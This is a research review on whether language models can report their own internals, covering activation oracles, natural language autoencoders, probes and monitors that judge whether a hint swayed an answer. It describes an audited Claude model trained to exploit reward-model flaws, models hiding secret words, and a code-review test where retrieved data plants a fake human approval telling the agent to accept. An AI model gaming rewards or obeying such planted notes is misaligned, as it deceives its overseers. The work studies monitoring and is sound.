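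The definition requires certainty, so these proofs do not rule out a self-report that is correct 98% of the time. Wolpert also derives limits for probabilistic devices, so some restrictions remain even when errors are allowed. A device asked "Is your answer no?" is still wrong every time, whether it answers yes or no. But monitors are seldom asked about the answer they are giving, and Wolpert also shows that for any single quantity with at least two possible values, some device can infer it.

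### Does incomplete self-knowledge mean confabulation?

Fields and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that self-representation "can at best be heuristic". They consider any finite system that exchanges information with its environment across a boundary. The system interprets this information using *reference frames*, physical standards of comparison such as a metre stick. Under their theorem, a system cannot use a frame to determine how many states that frame has, how much of the boundary it covers, or what it would return for every possible input. The system also cannot use the frame to determine these facts about its other frames, and one component of a system cannot determine them about another.

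In the proof, a frame receives fewer bits from the boundary than the mechanism that processes them needs. The frame therefore cannot access its whole mechanism, and Fields and colleagues think it would have to in order to count the mechanism's parts. Stating the count takes far less information, however. The number eight billion fits into 33 bits, and a language model can state its own number of weights if its developers included the figure in the training data. The theorem therefore limits what a system can find out by observing itself, but not what it can learn from others.

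For classical systems, the theorem also follows from a result by Edward Moore on black boxes, devices people can study only through their inputs and outputs. No finite series of measurements with finite resolution can establish which function a black box computes, because another function could fit every measurement so far and differ on the next. A finite series of tests can still show how a system behaves on the kinds of input the tests cover.

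Fields and colleagues apply the theorem to neural networks and conclude that a network cannot represent to itself whether it is in training or in use. An outside observer may be able to tell from the outputs. A language model might also guess correctly from clues in its prompt, but those clues come from its environment.

They accept that systems can have models of themselves, as long as these are incomplete and the system learns them with help from its environment. But they expect neural networks to confabulate explanations of themselves, as humans do, and call self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory". The theorem doesn't support a claim that strong. An incomplete self-report can still track the state it describes, just as a thermometer tracks temperature while leaving out almost everything else about the air. Only experiments can establish whether a self-report does this.

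### What the limits mean for a report about a hint

None of these theorems prevents a model from usually being right about whether a hint changed its answer. The question has two possible answers and concerns a finished event, and the report comes too late to affect the choice. The question is hard mainly because the correct label depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, and the run doesn't include that answer. A reader has to estimate it from traces, such as activations suggesting that the story itself favoured the other answer. The best possible score falls as the traces of changed and unchanged runs become more alike.

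On Oldfield and colleagues' task, the traces were clear enough for trained adapters to score close to perfect, even though the order of the layers limits the adapters as it limits the target. The adapters could evidently get enough information, either from the earlier activations or through a second pass over the text. An ordinary self-report has access to the same run, but the target has not been trained to use those traces.

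### Which limits an outside reader escapes

A reader outside the run avoids several of these limits, though only under certain conditions:

| Limit | When a reader outside the run escapes it |
|---|---|
| Deep activations reach only deeper layers | When researchers save the activations and insert them at an early layer |
| The weights are never an input | When the reader takes the weight file as data |
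| A prediction can defeat itself | When the target never receives the prediction |
| Observers cannot distinguish all states of a system that contains them | When the reader is not part of that system and has enough memory |
| A device cannot infer its own conclusion | When the question concerns the target's conclusion and not the reader's |
| Input-output tests cannot establish a complete function | Only when the reader has more than inputs and outputs |

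A copy of the target can meet most of these conditions as well as a different model can. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, for example, are adapted copies with saved activations inserted after their second layer. In a 32-layer model, a vector from layer 30 can pass through another 30 layers of the oracle, whereas at a later token of the original run it could pass through only two. A completely separate model has no advantage over a self-predictor if an operator shows its prediction to the target, because the target can then do the opposite.

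Fields and colleagues extend their theorem to outside observers, who cannot determine another system's complete input-output function either. Researchers who run a neural network are better placed than this suggests, because they can copy its weights and activations from the computer's memory. Fields and colleagues point out that even the code may not be enough, citing Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can work out what function an arbitrary program computes from its code. But that theorem covers all possible programs, including those that never stop. A particular network with a limited context has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a computer could list its response to each one. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens.

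An outside reader is also an inference device, so it can't infer its own conclusions, and checking it requires another reader. The target cannot guarantee that check if the reader infers the target and people can set the two up independently. Powell describes a one-way arrangement for ordinary computers, in which a separate process monitors another and sets a flag when it behaves abnormally, but the monitored process cannot monitor its monitor.

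Adding a third reader does not let the readers check one another in a ring, with A checking B, B checking C and C checking A, if each check must meet the standard Wolpert calls *strong inference*. A device strongly infers another if it can fix any setup of the other device and correctly give the conclusion that follows. If A strongly infers B and B strongly infers C, then A strongly infers C. No two devices can strongly infer each other, so C cannot strongly infer A. Readers that are only usually right may still catch many of each other's errors, depending on how much those errors overlap.

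## Does a model explain its own internals better than another model does?

Even though a model's self-knowledge is limited, a copy of the model might still read its activations better than a separate model would. The copy starts with the same weights, so it may already contain much of what it takes to interpret those activations. The *privileged-access hypothesis* is a testable form of this idea. In the version Belinda Li and colleagues use, the hypothesis is that models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations.

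Barez and colleagues use a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the model's advantage comes from internal variables that people could not reliably recover from its behaviour alone. An explainer could satisfy the weaker version but not this one, because a copy of the model might explain it better than a separate model does even if both report only what anyone could work out from the prompt. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires comparing explainers with each other and with a reader that has only the text.

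To compare explainers, researchers choose a target model and establish facts about its internals by a method that uses none of the explainers. They then train each explainer on the same questions and answers and score it on new ones.

### Three tasks with known answers

Belinda Li and colleagues ran this comparison on three kinds of question. In *feature description*, the explainer has to say what a direction in the target's activations responds to. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 of these directions, called *features*. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The explainer receives the direction as a vector in place of an input word and is told which layer it comes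 from. The researchers took the correct descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public platform that hosts feature descriptions.

*Activation patching* tests whether the explainer can predict the effect of replacing some of the target's activations. For example, the target should complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers run the prompt again, but at one token and in a quarter of the layers they swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the average of the swapped-in vectors and predicts whether the completion changes, and to what.

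*Input ablation* is the text-only hint task from earlier, in which the explainer predicts the effect of deleting "Hint: B". The researchers chose the hinted letter at random and balanced the questions so that the answer changed for about half of them.

The 8-billion-weight Llama explainers received the target's vectors unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B needed a translation matrix for each of the target's layers, and the researchers trained these matrices together with the explainer.

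### The target's relatives do as well as the target

A second language model scored each description of a new feature from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the Neuronpedia label. This model agreed with human judges about 81% of the time. Whole activations have no such labels, so a simulator model used the description to predict how strongly each token in a text would match the vector. The score was 100 times the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

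| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the target after chat training | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matrix starting from random numbers | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained matrix | 74.1 | 33.8 |
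| Lookup of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained copy of the target, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy beat Qwen3-8B and the 70B model, as the hypothesis predicts. But Llama-3-8B, whose weights differ from the target's, scored 77.0, slightly more than the copy's 76.2. The difference is smaller than the standard error of either score, so on new features the copy of the target did not measurably outperform a closely related model.

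Shared coordinates could explain why related models do so well, since separately trained models may use different directions for the same information. Suppose one model represents cities by the vector (1, 0) and rivers by (0, 1), and another model does the reverse. An explainer built from the second model would describe the first model's city vector as rivers, even if it knew a lot about cities. A matrix that swaps the two entries would correct the mistake. Closely related models may not need a matrix, because further training often leaves most directions where they were. Consistent with this, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a verbalizer and reconstructor trained together for one model, as a natural language autoencoder, still reconstruct the activations of its lightly fine-tuned descendants with little loss.

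The results for the 70B model support this explanation. In one version, the researchers first trained the matrix to convert the target's activation on a text into an approximation of the 70B model's own activation on that text. This raised the score from 63.9 to 74.1 on new features and from 12.6 to 33.8 on whole activations. The pre-training improved only the translation between the models' activations, without teaching the 70B model anything about how the target works. Belinda Li and colleagues also suggest that the similarity of the two models' activations predicts how well an explainer will do.

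The lookup in the table is further evidence that sharing the target's coordinates helps. It finds the training feature whose direction is closest to the new vector and returns that feature's description. It has no access to any model's computations, but it works in the target's coordinates, and on whole activations it beat both Qwen3-8B and the 70B model. Shared coordinates would also explain why the copy needed so little training. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B, which had to learn to translate the coordinates as well as do the task, reached 24% to 66%.

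If privileged access means an advantage over an outside reader with equal resources, the feature scores neither establish nor refute it. An explainer with a poor translation has fewer resources than the copy, so the comparison isn't equal. But even with the pre-trained matrix, the 70B model stayed 16 points behind the copy on whole activations. That gap may exist because a single matrix loses information that a better translation would keep, or because the copy has some other advantage.

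### Predicting the effect of a hint without any vectors

For the other two tasks, the target was Qwen3-8B, and the main comparison used one outside explainer, Llama-3.1-8B. An exact match requires the explainer to be right about both whether the output changes and what it changes to.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Activation patching, exact match | Hint removal, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
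| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Shared coordinates cannot explain the 25-point gap on hints, because neither explainer receives a vector. The copy probably does better because it works through the question in nearly the same way as Qwen3-8B, so it can find the answer Qwen3-8B would give without the hint. Llama-3.1-8B would have to learn from examples which questions Qwen3-8B gets wrong and which wrong answers it tends to give. The copy only needs to behave similarly to Qwen3-8B and doesn't need any record of the original run. A closely related model might do as well, as Llama-3-8B did on features, but the comparison did not include one.

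Having the target's weights was not enough without training. The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half of the answers changed. When the answer changed, the model named the new one 10.3% of the time. A model's self-reports can therefore be poor even if they become good after some training.

### The similarity objection

The comparison between a model and an outside predictor goes back to an experiment on behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own answers better, which they took as evidence of introspection.

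In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) argued that comparing a model with an unrelated one is too weak a test. Similar models tend to agree, and a model is most similar to itself, so a fair test needs a comparison model that is almost identical. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where a model's internal knowledge can be measured by the probabilities it assigns to strings. They found no evidence that a model's verbal judgments matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model.

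This result does not contradict the experiments with trained explainers, because Song, Hu and Mahowald questioned models without training them to report on themselves. But it does mean that the experiments reporting an advantage over unrelated models still have to rule out similarity between models as the cause. In the feature task of Belinda Li and colleagues, which included closely related models, the copy had no advantage over them.

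Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that models give in ordinary text. A model might read a patient's description, predict heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would answer for a patient who differs in at most two attributes. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

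(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% gives 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ran from 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped the predictors more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that a model wrote before its answer and could consult when explaining it. But the Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

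The advantage is consistent but small. The GPT-5 models' own explanations scored 35.9%, while explanations from models in other families scored 31.7%, about 88% as much. For Gemma 3, the figure was about 95%. Apparently, any capable model given the question and the answer can provide most of the benefit of an explanation here. The experiment also doesn't settle Song, Hu and Mahowald's objection, because every substitute came from a different family. A model from the same family that behaves similarly might have matched the original.

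A model's own explanation can also mislead. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

### When the text alone is enough

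The best explanations in these comparisons might still contain only information that is already in the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the activations, using the text alone as the baseline rather than another model. They call information *privileged* if people can get it from a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

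The study examined two methods for putting a model's activations into words. In *Patchscopes*, an explainer model that hasn't been trained for the task receives one activation and completes a prompt about it. In *latent interpretation tuning* (LIT), researchers first train the explainer on questions about activations, and it receives the activations of every token at one layer. The test questions were about facts such as the currency of the United States or the sport an athlete plays. The explainer had to answer from the target model's activations on a text that mentioned the country or athlete. The baseline was the same explainer model with the original text and the question, but no activations.

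With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and explainer, LIT and the text-only baseline both answered 64% of the questions correctly. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, LIT scored 61% and the baseline 68%. Patchscopes scored 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral. LIT did better than the baseline on athletes' sports with Llama, at 84% against 76%, but worse on the countries that foods come from, at 45% against 58%. An explainer could therefore score well on this test without any information from the target's internals.

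The explainers did receive activations, though, so they might have used them in some other way. Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave only that reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions. It averaged 64% over the six categories, the same as LIT. An explainer could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from general knowledge. The experiment does not prove that LIT works this way, but the test cannot rule it out.

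Accuracy fell sharply when the explainer came from another model family. LIT answered 79% of the currency questions when Llama read Llama's activations, and none when Ministral read them. On the other five categories, Ministral scored between 5% and 20%. Shared coordinates would again explain the gap. The questions were easy for Ministral as text, so it lacked a usable translation of Llama's activations rather than knowledge of the world.

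### Invented people and leaked knowledge

To separate the target's knowledge from the explainer's, Millicent Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes. They trained the target, but not the explainer, on these people's biographies and interviews. An explainer that reads the target's activations correctly should be able to report attributes it never learned itself.

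There were three versions of the data. In one, the attributes fitted the names, so that a person's name suggested their country. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the last, they made up both the names and the attributes. For country of origin, the share of correct answers was:

| Data on which the target was trained | Explainer's model, text only | LIT, with activations |
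|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Names and attributes made up | 0% | 0% |

The explainer reached 72% mostly by guessing from the names, using its own associations, rather than by reading the target's activations. When the attributes were shuffled so that they no longer fit the names, it failed almost completely, although the target had learned the shuffled facts in the same way. Given activations from the target trained on shuffled data, the explainer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones.

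The researchers repeated the experiment on made-up attributes with more people, at most ten possible values for each attribute, and an explainer that they had also trained on the invented world. LIT then scored between 15% and 33%. A linear probe on the target's activations scored only between 18% and 38%, so the made-up attributes may have been unusually hard to read from the activations. An explainer could therefore fail to report them even if it does use activations.

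The reverse experiment gives clearer evidence of leakage. The target was an ordinary Llama model that had no information about the invented people, while the explainer did, so a faithful reading of the target would have found no attributes to report. LIT still gave the correct made-up attribute in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Guessing among ten values would get some of these right, but the values themselves could only have come from the explainer.

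Leakage is hardest to notice when the explainer is a copy of the target. If a separate explainer fills gaps from its own knowledge, it will sometimes contradict the target, and an experimenter can catch the error. A copy has the same knowledge as the target, so its guesses will usually be right. They will be wrong when the target's state in a particular run differs from what the two models normally share. A monitor is most needed in those cases, and a high score on ordinary questions is little evidence that it will be accurate in them.

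### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues addressed this problem by testing whether an oracle could uncover secrets. They examined a model fine-tuned to play the game Taboo, in which it had to make a user guess a word such as "tree" without saying it. The oracle, an adapted copy of the original model, named both the goal and the word. Such a secret is a better test than a country's currency because it is missing from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues, under its own formal definition, that such fine-tuned secrets are the only cases in which a monitor with access to activations can outperform one with the transcript.

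Oracles are trained to answer questions about conversations, perform simple classification tasks, and predict the tokens before or after a series of activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that even narrowly trained oracles could generalize well, and that each added kind of data improved them further. But predicting nearby tokens also teaches an oracle to reconstruct text. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can then perform as well as one that truly reads the model's internals by answering from reconstructed text alone, which makes oracles hard to evaluate. Proposed remedies such as better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and stronger injection of the activations partly relieve the problem. According to the paper, a better unsupervised training task would probably bring larger gains.

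The wording of the question is another source of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings moved the scores by as much as ten points either way. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it generated an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. Their minimal training recipe probably made both faults worse. Still, any question contains clues that an explainer can use to construct a plausible answer.

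The practical benefit is also uncertain. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents with activation-reading tools, including oracles, did only as well as agents with just the transcript at predicting how a model would behave if the circumstances changed.

### What successful reconstruction rules out

Natural language autoencoders avoid leading questions, because the verbalizer describes an activation without being asked about anything in particular. Their training has a built-in test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build the reconstructor from the target's layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns the result into an estimate ĥ of the original activation h. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

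FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E stands for the average over many texts. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

If the descriptions did not depend on the activations, the reconstructor could do no better than return h̄ every time, and the FVE would be zero. A score of 0.7 thus rules out a verbalizer that produces generic text, so the description tracks the activation in the sense used earlier. It can still be false. If the verbalizer wrote "dogs" for every baking recipe and the reconstructor had learned to map "dogs" to baking activations, the reconstruction could be excellent even though every one of those descriptions would be false.

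Šekrst and Geld's central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. An experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, supports this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, his descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than his decoder did.

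The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more direct test, in which training started from descriptions that were implausible given the text, such as a claim that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, the reconstruction was nearly as accurate as usual, but 99.3% of the statements were still implausible. With the usual start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The post avoids calling implausible statements false, since they could conceivably be true of the computation, and leaves open whether the result holds at larger scale. Even so, training for accurate reconstruction evidently does little to make the descriptions more truthful.

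The descriptions stay readable mainly because of how training begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first teach both parts to work with Claude-written summaries of the text, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from the style of these summaries. In early experiments without the first step, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose.

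They also checked whether the verbalizer had hidden information in its choice of words or the order of its points. If it had, paraphrasing the description, shuffling it or translating it into French should have made the reconstruction much worse, but the FVE fell only slightly. This is evidence against a code in the wording, but not against one in the content, because a false statement about dogs is still about dogs after translation. In another test, they deleted single claims about the input text. On average, removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying any particular claim.

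The best support for the descriptions comes from experiments that edit them, rather than from the reconstruction score. In the carrot-and-rabbit couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the target's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line to fit the new rhyme. In another test, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led the model to give odd numbers more often. The edit contained no odd number, so it did more than give the model a word to repeat.

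These interventions show that the described content can affect behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but add that the edited vector may work like a new instruction in the prompt, so the original state could have been a belief, a representation of the task or a leaning towards one output. They raise a similar doubt about descriptions that mention a test. Such descriptions became rarer when researchers made the prompts more realistic, which would happen if the model had suspected a test, but also if its state merely registered that the prompts looked artificial.

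### A verbalizer that has not learned the secret

Leakage is also an issue in one of the method's most impressive results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The verbalizer was not trained on these documents, but its descriptions sometimes named the study. Agents using the verbalizer could find the cause of the misbehaviour without access to the audited model's training data.

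However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it inherited whatever that model had learned about the study and might have mentioned it with little help from the activation. Verbalizers trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward model, which suggests that inherited knowledge isn't the whole explanation, since the layer should matter less if it were. An auditor may not need to know whether a statement came from the activation or from inherited knowledge, because the knowledge is in the model either way, but a monitor that has to say what happened in a particular run does.

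A cleaner design is to train the verbalizer on the original model and then apply it, unchanged, to a fine-tuned descendant. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with Taboo models, each fine-tuned with an adapter to hint at a different word. Three descendants of the same original model processed identical text, and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each. It could not have produced these differences by reconstructing the text or drawing on its own knowledge, because the text and the verbalizer's weights were the same in all three cases and it had never learned which model hid which word.

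The difference must therefore have come from the activations. The design works because the reader uses the same activation coordinates as the target but lacks the secret. The result may also depend on the secrets being ordinary words. The made-up attributes that LIT failed to report were new to the explainer, and a reader may be unable to name something it has no word for.

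## How much does a probe gain from the model's own computation?

A linear probe, unlike an explainer, has little knowledge of its own that could leak into its answers. But a high score might not come from anything private to the target, because the text that the activations represent may be enough to predict what the target will do. Researchers can check for this by fitting the same kind of probe to another model's activations and comparing the scores.

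### What any model can represent about a question

Suppose a probe has to predict whether a target model will answer a question correctly. One question asks which river flows through Paris, and another asks who was mayor of a small town in 1911. Almost any language model will represent Paris as familiar and the town as obscure, so a probe on any of them could predict the target's success fairly well just by sorting questions by difficulty.

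Ashuach and colleagues express this by treating an activation as a combination of two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private.

The public part holds features of the question that any model could represent, such as its topic. The private part holds states specific to one model that help predict whether it will be right, such as whether it retrieved a fact. Nobody can separate the two parts directly, so the researchers compared probes that predict whether a target model will answer correctly. For each target, they fitted one probe to its own activations and others to the activations of two similar-sized chat models and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search and comparison. If the private part adds nothing, the target's own probe should do no better than the best of the others, and it may do worse if another model represents the public part better.

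The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, tested on three factual datasets and two mathematical ones. On the full test sets, the targets' own probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's own probe had a small lead on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success. Gemma may therefore represent questions better, which would give its probes an advantage with any target.

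Another test measured how much of the signal comes from names and topics. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, put them in a sentence beginning "This text discusses", and fitted new probes to the target's activations on that sentence. The new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on factual questions, and 76% on MATH, a set of harder problems whose vocabulary often reveals the topic. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, they scored no better than chance, since words like "savings account" reveal little about how many steps a problem takes. This test doesn't separate public from private information, because models may differ in which obscure names they know.

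### When models fail on the same questions

The tie on the full test sets may have occurred because the models have no useful private signals, or because an outside model's private signal can substitute for the target's. Substitution is possible because any two of the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Qwen's activations perfectly revealed whether Qwen would be right, the same signal would correctly predict whether Llama would be right for about 80% of factual questions, without containing any information about Llama's internals.

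To remove the substitute, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. If they had, a probe on Qwen's activations could have learned to detect whether Qwen would be right and then predict the opposite for Llama. It would have scored well only because of how the researchers had chosen the questions.

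On these disagreements, the target's own probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. It had no such advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, which appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

(AUROC_own − AUROC_outside) / (1 − AUROC_outside).

The difference in AUROC itself is smaller. When the researchers added a 32-billion-weight Qwen model to the outside readers, the advantage of the three original targets' own probes averaged 0.015 to 0.034 across layers, and two of the nine differences were no longer statistically significant. These figures imply that the targets' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57, not much better than guessing on these questions. At the best layers, the advantage was 0.030 to 0.081.

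Part of the gap may also come from a handicap on the outside probes. If a probe on Qwen relies on signs that Qwen will be right, those signs will mislead it about Llama on every question where only one of the two models is right. The gap still suggests that private signals exist, because probes using only public features wouldn't be expected to do so consistently better on the target's own activations. But it doesn't measure how much an operator would gain in practice. An operator also couldn't pick out these questions in advance, since that requires knowing the correct answers.

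The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers. It became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network and grew with depth, which is consistent with it coming from fact retrieval. In mathematics, no layer had a consistent advantage, and on GSM1K the outside probes were mostly better, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can represent. Timing could also explain the result, because the probes read the last token of the question, before the models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working for a mathematical problem but at most 32 tokens for a factual answer. The activations at the question can't reflect a slip that the model makes later in its working.

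### The same model in an altered context

Comparing different models cannot show whether a monitor needs the particular run that produced the behaviour, or whether it could do as well with a rerun of the same model on similar text. Oldfield and colleagues tested this on the hint task by keeping the target and the type of monitor fixed and changing only the run. The monitor was their adapter that switches on after the run, and they compared the original run with three others:

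- *Paraphrased*: another model reworded the forum story, keeping its meaning.
- *Serialized*: the original words stayed the same, but the story, hint and answer all appeared inside a single user message, with tags to mark the parts.
- *System-prompted*: the conversation kept its words and format, but began with an added instruction describing it as a replay.

The researchers trained a separate adapter on each version, using the labels from the original run each time. If a monitor needs only the words, or what the target can recompute from them, the adapters trained on the altered versions should do as well as the one trained on the original.

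The first experiment tested whether the adapters could read internal states at all. Each run added either a fixed random vector or its negative to Qwen3-14B's activations at the answer token, two-thirds of the way through the network. The text did not indicate the sign, but adapters could learn to report it.

They also built a second task, in which the target acts as an agent reviewing a proposed code change. The data it retrieves includes a note claiming that a human has already approved the change and telling the agent to accept it. The monitor has to say whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROCs were:

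| Monitor | Hint task | Code review task |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, original run | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Adapter, system-prompted | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Adapter, serialized | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Adapter, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Untrained self-report | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The adapter keeps most of its performance without the original run. Across four target models, the adapter on the original run beat the strongest altered version on the hint task by 0.004 to 0.014, which means it would correctly order 4 to 14 more of every 1,000 pairs of changed and unchanged runs. The smallest gain, on Gemma-4-12B, had a confidence interval that included zero. The difference can look larger once an operator sets an alarm threshold. For Qwen3-32B, the F1 score rose from 0.82 on the best altered version to 0.86 on the original. This score combines the share of changed runs that a monitor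 catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

The target's own computation may still be useful despite these small gains, because the experiment measures only what the original run adds to a close repetition, not what the target adds to a different model. The target's weights also produced the altered runs, and in two of the three versions they processed exactly the same story, hint and answer, so many of the activations were probably similar.

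Training made a much larger difference than access to the original run. The untrained self-report had access to the full original run and answered almost the same question as the adapter, but it scored 0.32 lower on the hint task. It scored 0.24 lower than even the adapter that read only paraphrased runs.

### What the answer margin reveals

The *answer margin* in the table requires no training and uses only two numbers from the original run. If q* is the hinted answer and q′ the alternative, the score is

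log p(q′) − log p(q*),

where p is the probability that the target gave each answer when the hint was present. If the target gave the hinted answer a probability of 55% and the alternative 45%, the score is about −0.2. With 99% and 1%, it is about −4.6. A higher score means that the target only narrowly preferred the hinted answer, so the hint is more likely to have tipped the balance.

On the hint task, the margin scored between 0.92 and 0.96 for the four models, within 0.05 of the adapters on the original runs. A monitor can therefore benefit from the original run without finding any representation of the hint's influence. A high AUROC may show only that the monitor has detected the target's uncertainty, which anyone with access to the target's output probabilities can measure.

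The margin is less reliable on the code review task. For Qwen3-14B, it scored only 0.56, while the adapter scored 0.94. For Gemma-4-12B, it scored 0.82 and the adapter scored 0.80, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero, and the adapter had less than half as many training examples. The margin also can't be computed for a long piece of writing, because it requires a short list of possible answers.

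The margin was also much weaker on runs whose label depended on the wording of the story. In 13% to 17% of the test runs on the hint task, the hint changed the target's answer under one wording but not the other. The researchers kept only stories for which the target gave the hinted answer under both wordings, so the label could differ only if the target's answer *without* the hint depended on the wording.

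Every monitor did worse on these runs, and the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The adapter on the original run had the highest average score for all four models, often with a larger lead than usual. One plausible reason is that the story's general meaning doesn't determine what the target would have answered, so more of the useful information is in the details of the particular run. Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

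In a related experiment, adapters read runs without a hint, then predicted whether a given hint would have changed the answer. For Qwen3-14B, reading the original run helped here too. Since those runs contained no hint, this suggests that the useful information isn't only a trace left by the hint. The adapters may have picked up how strongly the target favored its answer.

### Predicting the effects of other prompt edits

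The hint task has one kind of cue and two possible answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a wider range of behaviour, mostly using prompts from real conversations. An AI agent searched for unexpected behaviour in a target model's responses, edited the prompt and sampled new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

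The researchers then gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. In some conditions, it could also query the target's activations through an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Claude scored an AUROC of 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder.

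The tools did change individual predictions. With the autoencoder's descriptions, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but an operator who loses more from a missed cause than from a false alarm would be worse off with the descriptions.

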